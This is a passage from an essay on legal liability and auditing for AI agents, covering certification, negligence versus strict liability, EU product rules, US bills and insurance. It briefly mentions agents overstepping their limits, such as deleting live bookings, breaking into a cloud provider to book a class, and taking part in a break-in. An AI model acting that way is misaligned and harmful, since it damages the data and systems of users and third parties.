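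A company should record its reasons, with a protected time stamp, when it makes a decision. On Friday, an engineer might note that the backup restored correctly at six, that the agent can read the live tables but not change them, and that the remaining risk is confusion between two similar names. If something goes wrong on Saturday, a jury can compare the company's actions with what it knew on Friday. The note also limits what the company can say later, because its witnesses will have hindsight too. An entry such as "risk considered, low" would be of little use to either side because it leaves out the reasons.

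An auditor can judge a decision without knowing its outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss splitting trials so that jurors judge a defendant's care before hearing what happened, but jurors will almost certainly realise that there was an accident. In an audit, a clerk can remove everything dated after the decision from each file, then mix the few cases that led to harm with many that didn't. The auditor then has to judge each decision from the information left in the file.

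### Who could do the audit

The company's own staff know the system best and can look at anything, but they may report to the person whose work they are checking. Koopman describes a range of conformity claims, from "in the spirit of the standard", through approval by a team under the engineering manager, to assessment by a qualified outsider with a good record. For life-critical systems, he wants as much independence as possible. Internal staff are still the only people likely to be available on the Saturday of a move, so they can run the checks and an outsider can later examine a sample of them.

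Insurers have a financial reason to check that care was taken, but little reason to examine harm that their policies don't cover. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, suggest tying premiums to safety standards and certification, and recommend compulsory insurance for some uses. An insurer could also help with the shortage of evidence by pooling records from many operators. If 500 operators in similar unstable settings each had 60 clean runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 20 for a single operator.

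The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a certification scheme for AI agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in areas such as security, safety and reliability, with an annual audit and quarterly technical tests. The scheme requires companies to keep logs of an agent's actions for investigations, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. It is voluntary and mainly for companies that sell agents. The AI firm's certificate could therefore be good evidence that its coding agent had passed certain tests, but it might not cover the passwords that the dental company gave the agent. Zeltser advises buyers to find out exactly which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered.

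Regulators can demand records that a company would rather keep private, as NHTSA does for vehicles through recall reports and OSHA does for workplaces through inspections. Britain plans a regulator to monitor automated vehicles in use, and TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs* recommends that it track both early warning signs and later results, because crash statistics alone would not be enough. The dental software company has no comparable safety regulator, though a data protection authority might investigate if patients' records leaked.

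Several American states are considering or creating a role for private verification organisations. California has gone furthest with SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating organisations that assess the risks of AI systems and models. No company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The statute covers both the development and the use of AI, so operators as well as developers could present such an audit once the standards exist.

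Earlier versions of SB 813 would have protected companies much more. A March 2025 version offered civil immunity for certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A version quoted in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have required courts to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. The final wording suits changing settings better because a court can give an audit less weight if the database moved afterward.

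It is fair for Fathom, which promotes independent verification, to want expert standards beforehand, because judges and juries usually lack technical expertise. By the time they decide a case, the technology may also have changed so much that their verdict gives companies little guidance. An audit can give guidance sooner, but only if the auditor has a reasonably definite standard to apply. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point to CIO Dive when California's law passed.

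Other states have more limited schemes.

- Illinois requires large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its new safety act, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that it takes effect in two waves, with most provisions starting on 1 January 2027. The audits concern developers' plans for catastrophic risks, so they wouldn't cover an ordinary operator's database move.
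- Connecticut plans a pilot in which up to five private organisations check compliance with state laws on AI and data privacy, according to a bill analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). BABL AI (2026), an auditing firm, gives 1 July 2027 as the starting date in the act signed in May.
- Virginia has ordered only a feasibility study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) set a deadline of 1 November 2026 for the report. The study concerns standards for preventing personal injury and property damage, which makes it the closest of the three to negligence law.

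None of these state schemes yet measures how quickly an operator responds to a new hazard.

### Paperwork, expiry and paying clients

Certification can reward companies for producing documents, as critics of audits often say. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's controls. The best protection is to check things that are hard to fake on paper. An auditor can try the agent's password on the live server, cause a fault, or measure how long engineers spend on approvals. If engineers spent three seconds on each of 200 complicated changes, their signatures are weak evidence of careful review.

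An audit can also go out of date before anyone reads it. AIUC-1's quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of certification, but a weekend migration could easily fall between two of them. A certificate should list the conditions it depends on and lapse when the company changes the model, widens the agent's permissions or starts a migration. Evidence about how a company responds to change usually stays valid longer than evidence about its settings on a particular day, but it also loses value if the people responsible leave.

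The most difficult problem is who pays the auditor. Under AIUC-1, an agent's seller chooses the auditor, and auditing firms compete for repeat business. AIUC writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That gives them reason to be careful about the risks they insure, but less reason to worry about losses above their policy limits.

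California's law lets verification organisations take market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the payment doesn't depend on the result. But an organisation that gives unfavourable reports may still lose clients. A regulator or insurer, rather than the company, could choose the auditor and have a second auditor repeat a few of the checks.

Auditors can depend on the companies they audit for more than fees. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to investigate OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face break-in. METR also used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Few auditors could afford such an investigation without the company's help, though neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong.

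### A company's own policy as evidence against it

Och warns that claimants may use a company's internal AI policies and public promises as evidence of the care it should have taken. If the software company's table requires two engineers to approve each repair but only one did, the clinics' lawyers will show the table to the jury. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to promise as little as possible.

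However, a promise doesn't automatically set the legal standard. If one approval was enough for reasonable care, the company could argue that the second was an extra precaution, and that punishing it for skipping that precaution would discourage others from setting stricter rules than the law requires. The argument is much weaker if the company wrote down why it needed two engineers, because the missing approval then shows that it skipped its own safeguard against a known danger.

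Having no policy is also risky, because the company would have to explain why it ran an agent on a half-moved database with no plan, and it would have few records showing that anyone had been careful. Och recommends policies that are realistic, graded by risk and demonstrably in use. For the dental company, that might mean promising two approvals only for repairs to live data, and having software block each repair until both engineers approve it.

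An audit report carries a similar risk because it gives the company notice of whatever the auditor found. If the auditor reports on Friday that the agent's password opens both servers, and the agent still has that password on Saturday, the company will have to explain why.

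## Harm that happens despite reasonable care

An audit may instead show that the company did everything it should have done. Suppose the dental software company tested its backups, limited the agent's passwords and had an engineer review every run. An error that a careful engineer could easily have missed still causes the agent to delete some bookings made since the last backup. A patient loses an urgent appointment and their infection spreads. If nobody else was careless either, the patient has no negligence claim and bears the loss.

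The agent's autonomy does not cause this gap, since the patient would be no better off if a careful engineer had deleted the bookings by hand. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Stanford white paper which argues that autonomy should not by itself leave anyone's responsibility in doubt.

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (October 2026), Hawthorne asked whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm third parties. The same could be asked about cars, since careful drivers also sometimes injure people. The answer depends partly on how much harm remains, which depends on both how often operators choose to run their agents and how carefully they run them.

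### How carefully and how often

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell explained that negligence law controls how carefully people do something but hardly affects how much of it they do. Drivers who take reasonable care avoid liability however far they drive, even though every extra mile adds some risk. Under strict liability they would pay for any harm they caused, so they would have a reason to drive less.

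Suppose the software company has 40 jobs for its agent on the weekend of the move, 10 urgent and 30 routine. A review costs $60 and leaves an expected loss of $200 per run. A second review wouldn't help because the engineers miss the same errors.

| Per run | Urgent job | Routine job |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | $400 | $100 |
| Cost of review | $60 | $60 |
| Expected loss that remains | $200 | $200 |
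| Company's gain if it pays only for carelessness | $340 | $40 |
| Company's gain if it pays for all harm | $140 | −$160 |

Under negligence, the company does all 40 jobs. The 30 routine ones earn it $1,200 and impose an expected loss of $6,000 on other people. Under strict liability, it would do only the ten urgent ones.

A court could in theory find that the company was careless to do the routine jobs at all. But it would have to work out what each job was worth, and lawsuits usually concern the one run that went wrong and the precaution it lacked.

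Strict liability has a similar weakness on the victims' side. A clinic that always receives full compensation has less reason to limit its reliance on one supplier's database. Courts can reduce the damages awarded to a careless victim, but they seldom examine how much a careful victim exposed itself to the risk.

### When the company should have waited

The move would be over by Tuesday, so a court can consider the narrower question of whether the routine jobs should have waited until then. Waiting would cut the expected loss per run from $200 to $50 and remove the need for review, saving $210 a run in total. Delaying a routine job can't cost more than the $100 the job is worth. Reasonable care therefore required the company to wait, and the clinics could win an ordinary negligence claim by showing that it didn't.

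Clearing the backup error is harder to postpone, because until someone fixes it, the company has no fresh backup during the most dangerous days of the year. That could easily cost more than $210. But the company would also have to consider letting an engineer fix the error by hand.

Waiting is a realistic precaution when conditions will soon stabilize and the work can be delayed. On a building site, conditions may not stabilize until the building is finished, and a large city always has road works somewhere. An operator that waited for stable conditions there would never use its agent. Waiting also makes no sense for a drone that searches flooded streets for people on rooftops, because the flood is the reason for sending it. In these settings, a court can still consider whether it was reasonable to use the agent at particular hours and places, but Shavell's problem still applies to the total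 amount of use.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, such as blasting, that remain dangerous however carefully people carry them out. Under Section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must be "not one of common usage".

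The database move does not meet the first requirement because it mostly risks the loss of data and income, and a lost booking is unlikely to injure anyone. A driverless car can kill, but if it reliably stays out of closed lanes, the remaining risk may be no higher than in ordinary driving, which courts do not treat as abnormally dangerous. The operator of an autonomous excavator can remove most of the danger by running it after the other crews have left.

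A stronger candidate is a developer that tests a model it knows can break into hospital systems. An attack that shut down an emergency department could kill patients, and few companies run such tests. The claimant would still have to show that a highly significant danger remained even when the test system was properly isolated.

The accidents at PocketOS and Replit are weak evidence of danger that care cannot remove, because in both cases someone missed an ordinary precaution. A federal appeals court used similar reasoning in *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), after a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. The court refused to impose strict liability on the chemical's manufacturer, because carelessness had caused the leak and negligence law could deal with carelessness.

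As for common usage, many software companies already use coding agents. Driverless taxis are less common, but an activity can be in common usage even if only a few companies carry it on. The Restatement's commentary gives the example of electric wires and gas mains, which serve most buildings. By that reasoning, robotaxis might be in common usage in Phoenix but not in a city that has just allowed them.

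A claimant could define the activity more narrowly, as running an agent with delete access to a partly migrated database. That activity is probably uncommon. But the company could reply that reasonable care would have meant removing the delete access, in which case the claim would fail the first requirement.

### Who should pay when nobody was careless

Singapore's law has a form of strict liability from the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water from a reservoir burst into a neighbouring mine. A landowner who brings a dangerous thing onto land for a non-natural use can be liable if it escapes and causes damage. IMDA reports that some members of its working group found this a useful analogy for an agent's unexpected behaviour, while others were wary of classifying agents as dangerous things.

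The group's best argument for strict liability is that fault can be hard to prove. When an agent malfunctions, the fault may lie in the data its model learned from, and nobody can say definitively how many examples proper training requires. Some members therefore thought it nearly impossible for a claimant to show what went wrong. Strict liability would also spare users and third parties the cost of disputes over how several companies should share the blame.

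The group worried mainly about liability without clear limits and about moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else will pay. Suppose the supplier had to pay for everything done by the agent that broke into a cloud provider to book a class. Alice, the user, would then have less reason to repeat her instruction to check with her first.

As a middle course, the paper mentions a rule under which one party compensates the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault. A patient who lost $200,000 could collect it from the dental software company without investigating the AI firm's model. The software company is better placed to investigate and has a contract with the AI firm. But if nobody was at fault, whoever paid first cannot recover the money and bears the loss.

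IMDA's group suggested considering who benefits from the agent, how openly each party disclosed its risks, and whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent. In unstable settings, these factors usually favor having the operator bear the loss. The operator, not the patient, chose the date and gains from running the agent that weekend.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers to develop negligence law for developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most agents run. One of his reasons is that these models benefit people who never pay the developer, and negligence law takes better account of such benefits. Suppose a run is worth $150 to the software company and $150 to the clinics, and costs $260 in review and expected harm. The run is worth doing, but a company that had to pay the whole $260 would skip it. The argument is weaker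 for an operator that, like this company, can charge its customers for the benefit.

He proposes that developers owe a duty covering economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. He also proposes that courts adopt a malfunction rule. Under this rule, a claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something close to a crime or intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

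The malfunction rule would help the people whose documents leaked in the Singapore example, because a break-in is plainly close to a crime. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful, so those people might get no compensation. The rule would do less for a patient whose booking disappeared because of an easy mix-up between two similar tables.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, since what they find may count against them. He argues that no liability rule can fully solve this, so government bodies or neutral experts need to check developers' work before harm occurs.

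### Software under the EU's new rules

The European Union imposes strict liability for defective products, and its revised Product Liability Directive extends this to software, including AI systems. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to put it into national law. Software counts as a product whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

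A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that appears after sale, for example through an update or the lack of a necessary safety update. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

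The main defendants are manufacturers, including makers of components. Importers and some other suppliers can be liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU. An operator is not liable under the directive if it only uses someone else's agent, but it counts as a manufacturer if it builds the agent for its own use, or substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. A company that builds and runs its own robotaxis in Europe would be covered. The dental software company would not be liable as the agent's manufacturer, but it makes the appointment software, and a patient could try to argue that software that loses an urgent booking is defective.

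Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses.

| Loss caused by a defect | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A patient's infection or a road worker's broken leg | Yes |
| Psychological harm that a doctor would recognise as a medical condition | Yes |
| Family photographs deleted from a home computer | Yes, if the loss has a financial value |
| A clinic's booking records | No, because the clinic is a business and uses the data professionally |
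| A clinic's lost income | No |

A manufacturer can also avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. Some victims of unforeseeable behaviour will therefore still bear their own losses, and so will people injured by an agent that was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect.

### American proposals

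The main federal hacking law in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intent. Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing. Law professor Gabriel Weil warns that existing law may hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

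Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's terms.

- Parts of the hacking law would apply to an operator that knowingly runs an agent which "recklessly" causes hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.
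- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing or attempting hacking offences.

It is unclear how an agent can be reckless, since recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a risk. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's earlier description of the target as users who "deploy the agents in a reckless way", which makes more sense and would be easier for a court to apply. On either reading, the bill covers only hacking, and a developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so it would not help the patient in the database case.

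Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. A discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would also include strict liability for developers. It would treat an operator as a developer if the operator substantially modified or intentionally misused a product (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026)). Neither proposal appears to apply to an operator that simply runs an unmodified agent at a dangerous time.

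None of these proposals is law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that the next Congress will focus on cybersecurity, but describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain because of divided government. Bills that haven't passed lapse when that Congress begins in January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

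### Insuring the risk that remains

An operator's liability insurance generally pays only when the operator is liable. Under negligence, a patient harmed despite a company's reasonable care gets nothing from that company's policy, and any insurance payment has to come from the patient's own health cover. A clinic would likewise need its own business interruption insurance. Under strict liability, the operator would have to insure the remaining risk, and the premium could influence when it runs its agent.

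Suppose the software company makes 1,000 runs in settled conditions, each with an expected loss of $50, and 40 during the move, each with an expected loss of $200. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the total premium should be $58,000, or about $56 per run if the insurer charged the same amount for each. A routine job during the move brings in only $40 after review, so the company would postpone it even at this premium. But a job that brought in $100 after review would go ahead, despite its expected loss of $200. If the insurer charged $50 for settled runs and $200 for runs during the move, the company would postpone that job too.

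The insurer would need to know the setting of each run. The program that moves the tables could report when the move starts and ends, much as some cars send mileage data to insurers that charge by the mile. Prices for unstable settings would be rough at first because few operators have enough experience with them.

Insurers also have to worry about many customers having losses at once because, as Weil and colleagues point out, one model's failure could affect many applications. Suppose 500 operators each have a 1 per cent annual chance of a $2 million loss. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, and if the failures are independent, it will pay more than $24 million only about once in 500 years. If all 500 use the same model and fail together, the expected payment is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. An insurer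 that cannot survive that loss has to cap its cover or refuse some customers.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI, written by the insurance data company Verisk, to general liability policies. The broadest applies to bodily injury and property damage, so it could leave an operator uninsured for an accident involving an agent that runs on a language model. For directors' and professional liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI.

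Even a policy with no AI exclusion may leave a gap in the software company's coverage. Standard American general liability policies do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they ordinarily would not pay for the lost bookings. The company would need a cyber or professional policy, and should check before Friday whether that policy covers mistakes by its own agent as well as attacks by outsiders.
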